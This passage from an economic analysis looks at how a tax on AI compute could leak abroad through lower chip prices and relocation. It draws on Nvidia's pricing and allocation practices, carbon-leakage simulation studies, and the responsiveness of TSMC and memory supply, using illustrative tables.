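Support of this kind can work like a price cut. For example, if a guarantee from Nvidia lowered the interest rate on a five-year chip loan from 10 to 7 per cent, the borrower's annual payments would fall by about 7.5 per cent. In the one-price case with spare capacity, the tax lowered the price by 12 per cent, so better credit could give foreign buyers much of the same benefit without any change in the list price. A study that looked only at Nvidia's prices could therefore miss the chip-price channel.

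Nvidia is also getting better at controlling where its chips end up, though because of export controls rather than tax. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes a new location-verification requirement for cloud companies outside the United States. The software can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, which would usually be enough to identify the country, though not the building. Nvidia has not given a start date.

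Other restrictions apply to the cloud companies' customers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota for Nvidia's partners abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* reports a claim that Nvidia told cloud providers to lease its GPUs only to customers it had approved. Downing also puts the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips at $2.8 million after a surge. That premium shows how far prices can diverge when buyers cannot trade freely, but it comes from a legal ban and is weak evidence of Nvidia's willingness to set regional prices itself.

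A compute tax would also reverse the usual direction of smuggling. Pre-tax chip prices would be lowest in the taxed jurisdictions, so traders would want to export chips from them. A tax collected at purchase, with no refund on export, would stop most of this, since a trader in the example would pay 70 for a chip that sells for 60 abroad. If the government taxed only hours of use, a trader could buy the chip at 50 and export it untaxed. If the tax applied only to domestic customers, cloud companies could buy cheap chips at home and rent them to foreigners tax-free. Either kind of trade would push Nvidia back towards charging one world price.

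The zero-leakage case is therefore possible but unlikely to arise by itself. Nvidia has some of the tools it would need and a modest reason to use them, but its stated policy is not to. One world price, with some differences in financing, is the better starting assumption.

### When Nvidia rations its chips

So far, we have assumed that the price adjusts until buyers want exactly as many chips as Nvidia sells. If Nvidia instead charges less than that price and chooses which buyers get its chips, a tax can have two quite different results.

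With the same demand and a capacity of 30, Nvidia could sell every chip at 70. If it charges 50 instead, buyers order 50 chips before the tax, and Nvidia fills three-fifths of each order, which gives the taxed jurisdictions 21 chips and the others 9. The tax then reduces the taxed jurisdictions' orders from 35 to 21, while the others still order 15. Nvidia still has more orders than chips, so it keeps its price at 50 and fills five-sixths of each order. The taxed jurisdictions now receive 17.5 chips and the others 12.5, so the tax has moved 3.5 chips abroad without lowering the price.

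If Nvidia reserves 21 chips for the taxed jurisdictions, however many more they order, the tax raises the price of a chip there to 70, and buyers still want all 21. No chips move to untaxed jurisdictions. The government collects 20 per chip from the profit that buyers had been making on underpriced hardware. Even a large tax can leave quantities unchanged, as long as Nvidia's price plus the tax is no more than buyers would pay for their last allotted chip.

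Some evidence suggests that Nvidia charges less than the market would bear. Demand still exceeded supply in November, and Kress told investors that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips, which are several years old, at up to twice the original price. Rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60 per cent since its launch. A neocloud that expected such rents to last would pay much more for a chip than it would have at launch, and an increase of about 15 per cent in Nvidia's prices would take only part of the difference. Nvidia chose these figures for investors, and today's rents may not last for a chip's whole life. Still, the figures make it plausible that a low single-digit tax like the one in Wyden's plan would mostly reduce buyers' profits and free up very few chips.

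A heavier tax would cause some buyers to cancel, and Nvidia would then use its allocation rules to decide where their chips went. According to Kress, the company checks that a customer's data centre can receive and power the equipment and that the project has secured funding. For some customers with weak credit ratings, it also asks whether anyone has agreed to rent the capacity. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Nvidia has begun asking neoclouds for lists of their customers and each customer's needs, and that it can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule.

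Under such rules, a tax could move chips to other customers without anyone cancelling an order. The tax would lower a project's expected earnings, so the project might lose a lender or a tenant, and then its place in the queue. Nvidia would then offer the chips to the next customer with a finished site. That customer could easily be in the taxed country too, if companies there had enough unfilled orders and powered buildings. As long as the queue in that country is long, many of these chips will stay there, and the number that go abroad depends on how many untaxed sites are ready at the time.

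The outcome is also harder to predict when Nvidia decides who gets chips than when a market price does. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* describes how closely Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, watched the distribution of chips among cloud customers. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board is looking for a permanent successor, who may use different criteria. If Tunguz is right, Nvidia has a reason to favour neoclouds over hyperscalers, which are potential rivals as well as customers. If a tax mainly reduced orders from American hyperscalers, Nvidia might be glad to build up neoclouds abroad.

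Some evidence points against underpricing. TechSpot's *Nvidia deliberately kept GPU prices high through circular financing deals, report claims* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia had ordered more silicon from its manufacturer, TSMC, than it was comfortable with. According to that account, Nvidia pushed for more deals to finance its customers in mid-to-late 2026 so it could keep prices high. A company with a long queue of buyers should not need to lend them money to sell chips. Nvidia later slowed, shrank or paused some of these deals, including one with OpenAI.

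The two accounts can both be true. Nvidia could have had too much silicon while a lack of memory or powered buildings delayed finished systems. Some orders may also exist only because Nvidia guarantees the loans behind them. The shortage that Kress describes would then be real at current prices and credit terms, but could end more easily than the rents suggest.

The case of limited capacity with some rationing seems to fit best for a tax that began in early 2027. A light tax would mostly reduce buyers' profits. A heavy tax would free chips that Nvidia could sell to waiting customers, at home or abroad, without cutting its list price. If the shortage became a glut, Nvidia would have to cut prices, offer easier credit or order fewer chips, and the one-price case with spare capacity would become more relevant.

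### Pricing power among Nvidia's suppliers

Nvidia designs its accelerators but does not make them. TSMC produces the silicon, and three companies make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory built into each accelerator. These suppliers also have pricing power, which is why higher memory prices could raise the price of Nvidia's systems by over 15 per cent. A tax that reduces demand for accelerators may therefore lower the suppliers' margins as well as Nvidia's, and any discount from a supplier would let Nvidia cut its own price while giving up less profit.

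Adding one powerful supplier to the example with spare capacity shows how large this effect could be. The supplier sets its price first, then Nvidia adds its margin. Because buyers pay two margins instead of one, a chip would sell for 80 before the tax, and Nvidia would sell only 20 chips. The tax would then lower the world price by 10.5, which is 50 per cent more than when only Nvidia had pricing power. Taxed buyers would buy 6.65 fewer chips, untaxed buyers would buy 3.15 more, and the leakage rate would rise from 23 to 47 per cent.

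That figure probably overstates a tax's early effect. Nvidia buys much of its memory under contracts that last several years, so its suppliers would have no immediate reason to offer a discount. Memory makers could also sell to other customers. TechSpot notes that AI data centres have drawn memory production away from consumer devices and raised prices there, so a supplier that lost some accelerator orders could return to making memory for phones and personal computers without cutting its price much. In that case, some of the memory that taxed AI developers stopped buying would go into consumer devices instead of untaxed data centres.

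## What simulation models of carbon leakage find

Nobody appears to have simulated a compute tax, but climate economists have simulated the equivalent problem for fuel since the early 1990s. They usually use a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, a numerical model of linked markets and countries. The modeller starts with data on what each industry in each country buys, sells and exports, and adds elasticities, which set how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices. The modeller then imposes a carbon price on some of the countries, and a computer searches for new prices at which supply equals demand in every market. The leakage rate is defined as it is for compute, with emissions in place of chips.

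The results depend heavily on the elasticities, so they are closer to long calculations than to observations. But unlike the formulas for the chip market, the simulation models include relocation and the price channel together.

### Separating the two channels

If India burns more coal after Europe introduces a carbon price, its steelmakers may have taken over European production, or its power stations may be burning more coal because it has become cheaper. India's total emissions do not show how much each cause contributed.

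To separate the effect of fuel prices from that of trade, modellers simulate the same policy again but hold fuel prices at the levels they would have had without it. One method is to add a tax on fuel output that exactly cancels the price drop. In this second run, Indian steelmakers still win customers from Europe, but fuel gets no cheaper. Any leakage that remains comes from trade, and the difference in leakage between the two runs is an estimate of the fuel-price channel.

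Boeters and Bollen ran this test in WorldScan, a CGE model with nine regions and 13 sectors. Each coalition must cut its 2020 emissions to 80 per cent of their 2004 level, then cut further to offset any leakage. The supply elasticity is 4 for coal and 1 for oil and gas, though the literature behind these values is sparse and mostly old. The table shows leakage rates for three coalitions under two ways of modelling fuel supply.

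| Coalition | Fuel supply model | Leakage | Leakage with fuel prices held | Leakage with full border adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Fixed resource (usual) | 33.1% | −1.0% | 27.0% |
| Industrialised countries except Russia | Fixed resource (usual) | 24.3% | 0.4% | 19.7% |
| The same plus China | Fixed resource (usual) | 27.8% | 5.7% | 26.0% |
| Europe | Constant elasticity | 30.5% | 2.3% | 24.9% |
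| Industrialised countries except Russia | Constant elasticity | 17.9% | −0.6% | 14.1% |
| The same plus China | Constant elasticity | 10.0% | 1.9% | 8.9% |

Nearly all the leakage disappears when fuel prices cannot fall. In the usual version of the model, keeping fuel prices from falling also lowers the carbon price Europe needs, from $29 to about $15 a tonne. One reason is that Europe no longer has to make up for leakage. Another is probably that European buyers no longer get cheaper fuel before tax. In the worked example for chips, a similar fall in pre-tax prices weakened the compute tax at home.

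Böhringer, Lange and Rutherford (2010), in *Optimal Emission Pricing in the Presence of International Spillovers*, also find that fuel prices cause most leakage from American and European climate policy. They note that trade in energy-intensive goods accounts for only a small share of emissions. Much of the rest comes from cars, buildings and power stations, which cannot move abroad in response to a carbon price.

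### How much depends on fuel supply

*Border Carbon Adjustments Revisited*, a draft by Böhringer, Fischer and Rutherford, varies the supply elasticities directly. In its main scenario, the G7 countries and the rest of the EU charge $75 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The border adjustment charges imports of metals, chemicals and mineral products for the emissions from making them, and these countries change their carbon price to keep world emissions the same.

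| Fuel supply | Leakage | Leakage with border adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Half as responsive to price | 19.5% | 17.1% |
| Main scenario | 11.2% | 8.7% |
| Twice as responsive | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| Fuel prices held constant | −2.1% | −6.2% |

Halving or doubling the trade elasticities has a much smaller effect, with leakage staying between 10.1 and 12.9 per cent. Raising the carbon price from $50 to $100 increases leakage only from 10.9 to 11.5 per cent, which fits the derivation for chips, where the leakage rate hardly depends on the tax rate. Leakage falls as the coalition grows, from 21.1 per cent for the EU alone to 10.4 per cent for the whole OECD. The figures may differ in the later version of the paper, but Böhringer, Dube and colleagues (2026) still treat how strongly supply and demand respond to price as one of three main determinants of a border adjustment's effects.

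In Böhringer and Rosendahl's simulations of EU policy, the fuel-price channel causes more leakage than trade does unless fuel supply is quite elastic and fuel demand quite inelastic. More elastic supply reduces leakage through fuel prices but increases leakage through trade, probably because foreign factories can then expand without pushing up the price of their own fuel.

In these simulations, the two channels also reinforce each other. A plausible reason is that production that moves abroad gets the lower fuel price too, so it uses more fuel than it would have at the original price. The same could happen with chips, although relocation sustains world demand for them, which limits the fall in their price.

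### Why leakage can rise in a large coalition

In the usual version of WorldScan, adding China to the coalition raises leakage from 24.3 to 27.8 per cent, even though fewer countries remain outside. The cause lies in how the model represents a coal mine. Output depends on a fixed natural resource, such as a coal seam, and on everything else, such as labour and machinery. The supply elasticity is then:

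supply elasticity = σ × (1 − resource share) / resource share

The resource share is the part of the coal's value that goes to the owner of the seam, and σ measures how easily labour and machinery can replace the resource. For China in 2020, the resource share is 0.59, so σ has to be about 5.7 to give a supply elasticity of 4. But a σ above 1 means that the seam can produce some coal without workers or machines. Boeters and Bollen's formula gives a minimum output for China of about 53 per cent of the baseline.

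A strict climate policy pushes coal demand towards that minimum. Supply then almost stops responding to price, the price of coal in the coalition collapses, and mines export the coal that the coalition can no longer burn. India responds most strongly. At the peak, each further tonne that the coalition cuts adds almost 14 times as much to India's emissions as the first tonne did.

Boeters and Bollen consider this an artefact of the model. When they hold the supply elasticity constant, leakage for the coalition with China falls from 27.8 to 10 per cent. They say they cannot rule out the higher figure, because nobody has estimated how fuel supply behaves under such a strict policy.

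A minimum output is more realistic for a chip factory over a year or two than for a coal mine, where it makes little sense without miners. Once a chip factory's owner has paid for the building and machines, selling chips at a low price may be better than leaving the factory idle. A severe compute tax could therefore cause more leakage at the margin than a mild one until chip makers had time to cut investment.

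The steep rise also depends more on whether the coalition includes fuel exporters, which have unwanted coal to sell, than on the coalition's size. Boeters and Bollen note that a coalition with fuel exporters could restrict its exports. If the United States taxed compute, it could similarly restrict sales of chips that its companies design.

### What border adjustments can reach

A border adjustment makes importers pay a charge that matches the domestic tax. Boeters and Bollen say this charge cannot systematically influence leakage through fuel prices. That seems hard to reconcile with Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz's simulation of an EU carbon price of $100 a tonne in *The potential of Carbon Border Adjustments to foster climate cooperation* (2026). The EU's border adjustment reduces leakage in that simulation from 40 to 15 per cent, according to Crisis Response Journal's *The ripple effect of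 Europe’s carbon price* (2026).

Without the adjustment, EU emissions fall by 505 million tonnes a year and world emissions by 305 million, so 200 million tonnes leak. With it, world emissions fall by 399 million tonnes. At a leakage rate of 15 per cent, this implies that EU emissions fall by about 470 million tonnes, of which about 70 million leak. The EU cuts less with the adjustment, presumably because more heavy industry stays there, but emissions elsewhere rise by much less.

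Crisis Response Journal attributes the 40 per cent to both channels, foreign producers taking over energy-intensive production and lower world fuel prices, without dividing it between them. Boeters and Bollen's claim is only about fuel prices, so both results can be true. A border charge can also reduce total leakage by more than the trade channel originally contributed. In Boeters and Bollen's European case, leakage with fuel prices held constant is −1 per cent without a border adjustment and about −10 per cent with a full one, because foreign exporters sell less to Europe than before the policy and so burn less fuel. That saving offsets some of the leakage caused by cheaper fuel, but fuel is still cheaper for everybody else.

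Böhringer and colleagues' draft supports this explanation. The border charge cuts leakage by about 2.5 percentage points whether leakage starts at 6 per cent or 19.5 per cent. If the charge acted on the fuel-price channel, it should cut leakage more when that channel is larger. Instead, it cuts leakage more, by about 4 points, when fuel prices are held constant, which shuts off that channel. This may be because the fuel that foreign exporters stop using can't then become cheaper for other buyers.

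The European result is still unusually large, with leakage reduced by more than 60 per cent, compared with about a fifth in Boeters and Bollen's European case and in the draft's main scenario. *Pricing Carbon at the Border* (Fischer and Droege, 2020) reports reductions of one-third to one-half in earlier modelling. Production probably responds more strongly to trade costs in the European simulation, which uses what Beaufils and colleagues call a "New Quantitative Trade model" in their 2024 working paper. But Ni, who also uses a quantitative trade model, finds that the EU's border charge reduces world emissions only modestly because of leakage through energy markets.

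Border charges can indirectly reduce leakage through fuel prices if they persuade other countries to adopt the tax, because fewer untaxed buyers are then left to take advantage of cheaper fuel. In the simulation by Beaufils and colleagues, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan introduce carbon prices to avoid the EU's charge, and the reduction in world emissions grows from 399 to 691 million tonnes.

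For compute, the equivalent would be a charge on AI services that untaxed data centres sell to customers in the taxed jurisdictions. This could cover a larger share of the problem than a border charge does for carbon. In Böhringer and colleagues' draft, the emissions in the imports subject to the charge equal only 3.1 per cent of the coalition's own emissions, whereas much of the cost of providing an AI service is compute. The charge would apply to an American company that moved a training run to Canada and sold the model in the United States, but not to a Canadian developer who bought cheaper chips and sold only to Canadians, or who gave the model away.

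An import charge also doesn't help taxed companies compete for customers abroad. Refunding the tax on exports would, but in the draft it only lowers leakage from 8.7 to 8.4 per cent. A refund might matter more for AI companies with many foreign customers. But a company can train a model once and sell access to it in every country, so the tax authority would have to decide how much of the tax on a training run to attribute to each sale.

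### From fuel to chips

The basic mechanism and the importance of supply elasticity carry over to chips, but the leakage rates do not. Fuel prices cause most carbon leakage partly because most fuel use is tied to a place. But a training run can take place wherever there are chips and power, and users may not notice which country a model runs in, so relocation could easily cause more leakage than lower chip prices do, the reverse of the usual result for carbon.

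Habermacher (2015), in *Carbon Leakage*, points out that the gradual depletion of fuel suggests leakage close to 100 per cent in the long run, since a barrel that one country saves today can be sold to another later. But a factory that makes fewer chips this year doesn't have more to sell next year, apart from some unused materials, so long-run leakage should be lower for chips than for fuel.

The supply of existing chips is close to fixed, as in the earlier example with 100 per cent leakage. Unlike fuel, which is used up when burned, an accelerator can run for years and change owners. If a tax on hours of use made older chips unprofitable at home, their owners could sell them abroad, and no fall in production would offset those sales. Export controls and the cost of moving whole systems would limit this trade.

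Delay has a value for chips that it lacks for coal, because chips age while coal holds the same energy whenever someone burns it. A developer who gets a chip two years late has a weaker chip relative to the best then available. High rents for Nvidia's older Hopper chips suggest that this loss can be small while computing is scarce.

Most CGE models also assume that fuel sellers compete. Böhringer and colleagues note that leakage through the oil market may drop drastically, or even become negative, if the oil cartel OPEC restricts output to protect its profits. Nvidia could similarly reduce leakage if it held its price when demand fell. But an OPEC member that pumps less oil today can sell that oil later. If Nvidia makes fewer chips, it saves only the cost of production, and chips it has made but not sold may go out of date. It therefore has less reason to hold back chips it has already paid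 for.

A carbon price may even lower emissions in other countries, because it can encourage companies to develop cleaner technology that then spreads, as Cameron and Baudry (2022) describe in *The case for a Carbon Border Adjustment*. A compute tax would likewise encourage companies to get more out of each chip, but if their methods spread, untaxed developers could train stronger models on the same hardware. A government worried about dangerous models might then face more risk abroad even if the number of chips there did not change.

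Adapting an existing CGE model to chips would take considerable work. The draft's data describe the world economy in 2017 and group computers and electronics with cars, clothing and food products in one manufacturing sector. A modeller would have to separate accelerators from the rest of that sector, add cloud rentals, and find elasticities that nobody appears to have estimated.

### Whether relocation would keep chip prices up

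The earlier worked example can show how much relocation limits the fall in the chip price. As before, the coalition accounts for 70 per cent of world demand, the tax is 20 per cent, and all elasticities are 1. Suppose now that some share of the coalition's computing moves abroad, where buyers pay only the world price. Changes in compute are percentages of the pre-tax world total, and the numbers are again illustrative.

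| Share of coalition's compute that moves | World price | Taxed compute | Moved abroad | Extra compute abroad from cheaper chips | World compute | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −7.0% | −9.1 | 0 | +2.1 | −7.0 | 23% |
| 10% | −6.3% | −15.6 | +7.0 | +2.3 | −6.3 | 60% |
| 50% | −3.5% | −40.8 | +35.0 | +2.3 | −3.5 | 91% |
| 100% | 0% | −70.0 | +70.0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

When computing relocates, the chip price falls by less, but only in proportion to the share of the coalition's computing that moves. If a tenth moves, the price falls by 6.3 per cent instead of 7. Even if half moves, the extra compute from cheaper chips stays about the same, because the smaller price drop benefits more buyers abroad, including the companies that have just moved.

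The leakage rate is a poor guide here to the tax's effect on world compute. When a tenth of the computing moves abroad, the rate rises from 23 to 60 per cent, but the cut in world compute shrinks only from 7 to 6.3 per cent. Most of the increase in the rate comes from counting the computing that moved as both a loss at home and a gain abroad.

Moving also takes time, because a company that wants to leave needs a building with enough power, and it might postpone its chip orders until it has one. Chip prices could then fall further in the first year or two than the table suggests, and partly recover as the new data centres opened. Untaxed developers who already had space and power would gain most from the delay.

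In the example where half of the coalition's computing would otherwise leave, a border adjustment that kept it at home would double the cut in world compute, from 3.5 to 7 per cent. It would also double the fall in the chip price, so developers already abroad would increase their purchases by twice as much.

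## How far chip supply responds to a fall in demand

If a compute tax reduced orders for AI chips, chip makers could keep producing and accept lower prices, switch their factories to other products, or build fewer new factories. Leakage through lower chip prices would be highest if they kept producing. The present shortage suggests they would do so in the first months of a tax. The shortage is weaker evidence about later years, because raising chip output is much harder than lowering it.

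### From wafer to server

TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, prints an accelerator's logic circuits, which do the calculations, on a silicon wafer. It then joins pieces of the finished wafer to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a step called advanced packaging, and other companies build the packages into servers.

Logic wafers and memory are the tightest stages of chip production, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Its 3-nanometre lines, which produce Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and Google's TPUs, ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run near or above 100 per cent, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance. Customers have booked the newer 2-nanometre lines through 2028, and a new factory takes two to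 four years to build.

In July 2026, TSMC raised its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It kept that budget in October while raising its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Nearly 20 factories are under construction, according to a Chinese transcript of the October call. New 3-nanometre plants should start volume production in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027, followed by another in Taiwan and one in Japan in 2028. Even so, TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박's *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (2026). Its total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year.

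Memory supply is at least as tight. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reports that SK hynix's long-term agreements with 14 major customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and that the company expects the shortage to last through 2030. SK hynix told investors that its HBM and ordinary memory (DRAM) were effectively sold out through 2029, counting deals still under negotiation. It also claimed on the call that customers want more than twice what it can supply, according to 권 and 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. SK hynix is only part of the market, and the investment firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook it in HBM revenue in the third quarter. But Micron, the third producer, also warned in December 2025 that the industry's supply would stay well short of demand.

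In May, CNAS cited a description of packaging capacity as "tight but easing". But in July, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found that capacity was still short in September. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that TSMC may raise the price of CoWoS, its main packaging technology, by up to 20 per cent, though the company has not confirmed this.

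Packaging capacity is growing quickly. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates it at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with 260,000 planned by 2028. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027. Equipment for existing plants arrives in six to eight months, but a new plant needs three years to reach full output, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026). CNAS does not list server assembly, the last stage, among the bottlenecks.

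Every accelerator needs logic, memory and packaging, so output can grow only as fast as the slowest stage allows. Buyers are already using less of the scarcest part in each accelerator. SK hynix says some customers are moving from 12-layer to eight-layer stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which lets them build more accelerators from a limited supply.

### The first year of a tax

Nvidia has promised to buy far more from its suppliers than it currently uses. Shilov puts these commitments at $390 billion in November, up from $279 billion. The goods Nvidia sold last quarter cost it about $29 billion, so the commitments equal more than three years of costs at that rate, or between six and seven quarters if costs keep growing by 20 per cent a quarter. Memory accounts for a large part of the commitments, and its share already came to $160 billion in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia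 revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

These commitments give Nvidia a further reason to finish its chips and sell them at a discount, because it has to pay for the wafers and memory anyway. Some commitments may let Nvidia postpone deliveries, which would soften this effect, but memory makers have tried to prevent such delays. SK hynix's contracts include deposits to ensure that customers follow through on their plans. The company has also settled its 2027 HBM volumes and prices with its main customers, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영* (박, 2026).

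The longer memory contracts typically last five years and set a range within which the price can move, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). If the memory market weakened, the contract price could fall to the bottom of its range while the volume stayed the same. An untaxed developer would benefit from the lower price and steady volume if Nvidia passed on the saving.

Unfilled orders also limit how far output would fall. If customers want twice as much memory as SK hynix can make, a tax that cut their requests by 14 per cent would still leave them wanting 1.7 times as much as it can make. But requests may exaggerate real demand. CNAS reports that chip buyers placed duplicate orders during the shortage that followed the pandemic, and that manufacturers that expanded to fill them ended up with idle capacity and heavy losses. Wei told analysts in July that he believed each customer's forecast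 but not the total.

Nvidia's China business gives a small example of chip capacity shifting to buyers elsewhere when demand falls in one country. In March 2026, regulatory uncertainty stalled sales there of the H200, an older accelerator. CNAS reports that Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity it had reserved for the H200 to Vera Rubin chips, for which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had confirmed orders. A compute tax during a similar shortage would probably also shift capacity to buyers outside the taxing country, which would mean away from American buyers if the United States levied it.

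### Phones and computers as other outlets

Over one to three years, suppliers could shift wafers and memory back to the phone and computer makers that AI companies have outbid. CNAS cites forecasts that expensive memory will shrink the PC market by 11 per cent and the smartphone market by 13 per cent in 2026, so suppliers would have many lost sales to recover.

AI chip supply can probably shrink more easily than it can grow. Suppliers can switch existing factories from AI to phones, but switching back gets harder as fewer phone orders remain to displace. AI already accounts for most demand for DRAM memory, and making more memory in total requires new clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made.

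SK hynix's results show that supply has responded only weakly to rising prices. Nam reports that revenue rose by 328 per cent in a year and operating profit by 632 per cent. The totals in SK hynix (2026) imply that operating costs rose by only about 63 per cent. If output grew as fast as costs, the average price rose about 2.6-fold, and the implied supply elasticity is 0.5. If output grew by 25 per cent, the elasticity is just under 0.2. Both values are probably too high, because some of the growth came from investments that SK hynix made before prices rose.

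TSMC told investors in July that it could shift some logic capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes. Smartphones still brought in 21 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter, against 68 per cent for high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips. CNAS also reports that TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case AI demand collapses. Switching to phone chips would take time, because a wafer already in production for an accelerator cannot become a phone chip. The freed capacity could also go to another AI chip designer instead of a phone maker. Chen reports that Amazon's chip unit recently gained more 3-nanometre capacity as TSMC adjusted to changing orders.

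Memory makers have a stronger incentive to move production away from AI. SK hynix expects next year's higher HBM prices to narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM, which implies that ordinary DRAM is currently more profitable. But a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte of HBM that AI companies gave up would free capacity for three or four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Phone and PC makers would buy all of that only at a substantial discount. AI data centres also buy ordinary DRAM, and a tax would reduce that demand too.

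A simple formula shows how much these other outlets matter. Let a be AI's share of the supply of an input, d the demand elasticity of its other users, and H the supply elasticity for the input as a whole. The elasticity of supply to AI is then:

elasticity of supply to AI = (H + (1 − a)·d) / a

For example, suppose AI uses 60 per cent of the input and total output is fixed, so H is zero. If the other users' elasticity is between 0.5 and 1, the elasticity of supply to AI is between 0.33 and 0.67. If total output responds a little, with H at 0.3, the upper figure rises to about 1.2. The elasticity shrinks as AI's share grows, because the other users then buy too little of the input to absorb a large cut in AI demand.

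Chip supply shrinks only if Nvidia's suppliers notice the fall in demand. They might not, because Nvidia could lower chip prices by cutting its own margin, without paying less for wafers and memory. If it did this to keep sales up, it would go on ordering as before, and TSMC and the memory makers would have no reason to make parts for phones instead.

### Factories that companies never build

Beyond about three years, chip makers can adjust by building less capacity. TSMC's Wei said that the schedule for spending the additional $100 billion the company had promised for Arizona depended mostly on market conditions and customers' demand. SK hynix plans to build the shells of new factories early but open the clean rooms in stages, adding equipment only as demand requires.

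Chip makers would cut these plans only if they expected the tax to last. Wei said in April that building a factory takes two to three years, so today's decisions depend on demand near the end of the decade (techsoda, *TSMC Q1 Earnings*). A tax that the next government might repeal would affect those plans less than a permanent one would.

The table gives a plausible supply elasticity for each period. These are judgements based on contracts, alternative uses and building times, not statistical estimates. The other columns show their effects in the earlier example of a 20 per cent tax in a competitive market.

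| Time after the tax begins | Supply elasticity | World price | World compute | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0 to 0.2 | −14% to −11.7% | 0 to −2.3% | 100% to 60% |
| One to three years | 0.3 to 1.2 | −10.8% to −6.4% | −3.2% to −7.6% | 50% to 20% |
| After three years | 1 to 3 | −7% to −3.5% | −7% to −10.5% | 23% to 9% |

The first row is the most reliable because it rests on existing contracts and factories, and the last is the least reliable. If chip makers could add or drop factories at roughly constant cost, the elasticity could be well above 3 and leakage would almost vanish. But if AI demand stayed far above supply for the rest of the decade, even a heavy tax might not lead anyone to cancel a factory.

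### Could lower demand make chips dearer later?

The formulas are based on the assumption that each additional chip costs more to produce. Over several years, however, producing more chips could lower the cost of each one, because manufacturers learn from experience, large factories can be cheaper per chip than small ones, and the fixed cost of designing a chip is spread over more sales. If a tax shrank the industry, chips could therefore eventually cost more everywhere, and the chip-price channel would reduce compute abroad.

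Albrecht raises learning by doing as a possible argument for subsidising compute. As companies make more GPUs, they learn to make them at lower cost, which benefits later buyers, so the industry's supply curve may slope downwards. He doubts that this justifies a subsidy, since Nvidia may capture almost all the benefit of its own experience. This matters less for leakage, because even if all the learning takes place inside Nvidia, lower costs give it some reason to charge less.

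TSMC's accounts offer some support for the idea that chips become cheaper to make as producers gain experience. The company expected the rapid start of 2-nanometre production to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, evidently because new processes have high costs at first. But part of that reduction comes from expensive new equipment, which experience does not make cheaper.

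Suppose that learning cuts unit costs by 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubles, an illustrative rate rather than an estimate for accelerators. If a tax permanently reduced world output by 7 per cent, cumulative output would eventually be about 7 per cent lower too, and unit costs about 2.4 per cent higher. In the competitive example, this tax also lowers the price by 7 per cent, so the higher costs would offset only a third of the fall. At a supply elasticity of 3, output falls by 10.5 per cent and costs rise by 3.6 per cent, which roughly cancels the fall in price.

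Nvidia's high margin weakens the effect on chip prices, because production costs are only about a quarter of its revenue. A 3.6 per cent increase in those costs would add less than 1 per cent to the price if Nvidia passed it on dollar for dollar. TSMC would also keep learning from production if phone makers took over some of its wafers.

Fixed design costs seem too small to change the result for Nvidia. The company reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion last quarter, including research and development, or about 8 per cent of revenue. Spreading those expenses over 10 per cent fewer chips would raise the cost of each chip by less than 1 per cent of its present price. The increase would be much larger for a smaller rival with the same design costs, and if that rival left the market, Nvidia would face less competition.

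Slower improvement in chips could matter more than any of this. CNAS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that performance per dollar improves by around 30 per cent a year. At that rate, if a tax delayed each new generation by three months, a given amount of computing would cost almost 7 per cent more, enough to cancel the price fall in the example with an elasticity of 1. Whether a tax would cause such a delay is unknown. TSMC says that developing a new process and bringing it to high-volume production takes five to seven years, so the processes due by 2029 are probably too far along for a new tax to slow them much.

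### What memory cycles suggest

In the memory chip industry, high prices have repeatedly encouraged companies to build factories that opened years later, often after demand had weakened. Prices then collapsed, and companies stopped investing until the next shortage. CNAS reports that these cycles reduced the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three today.

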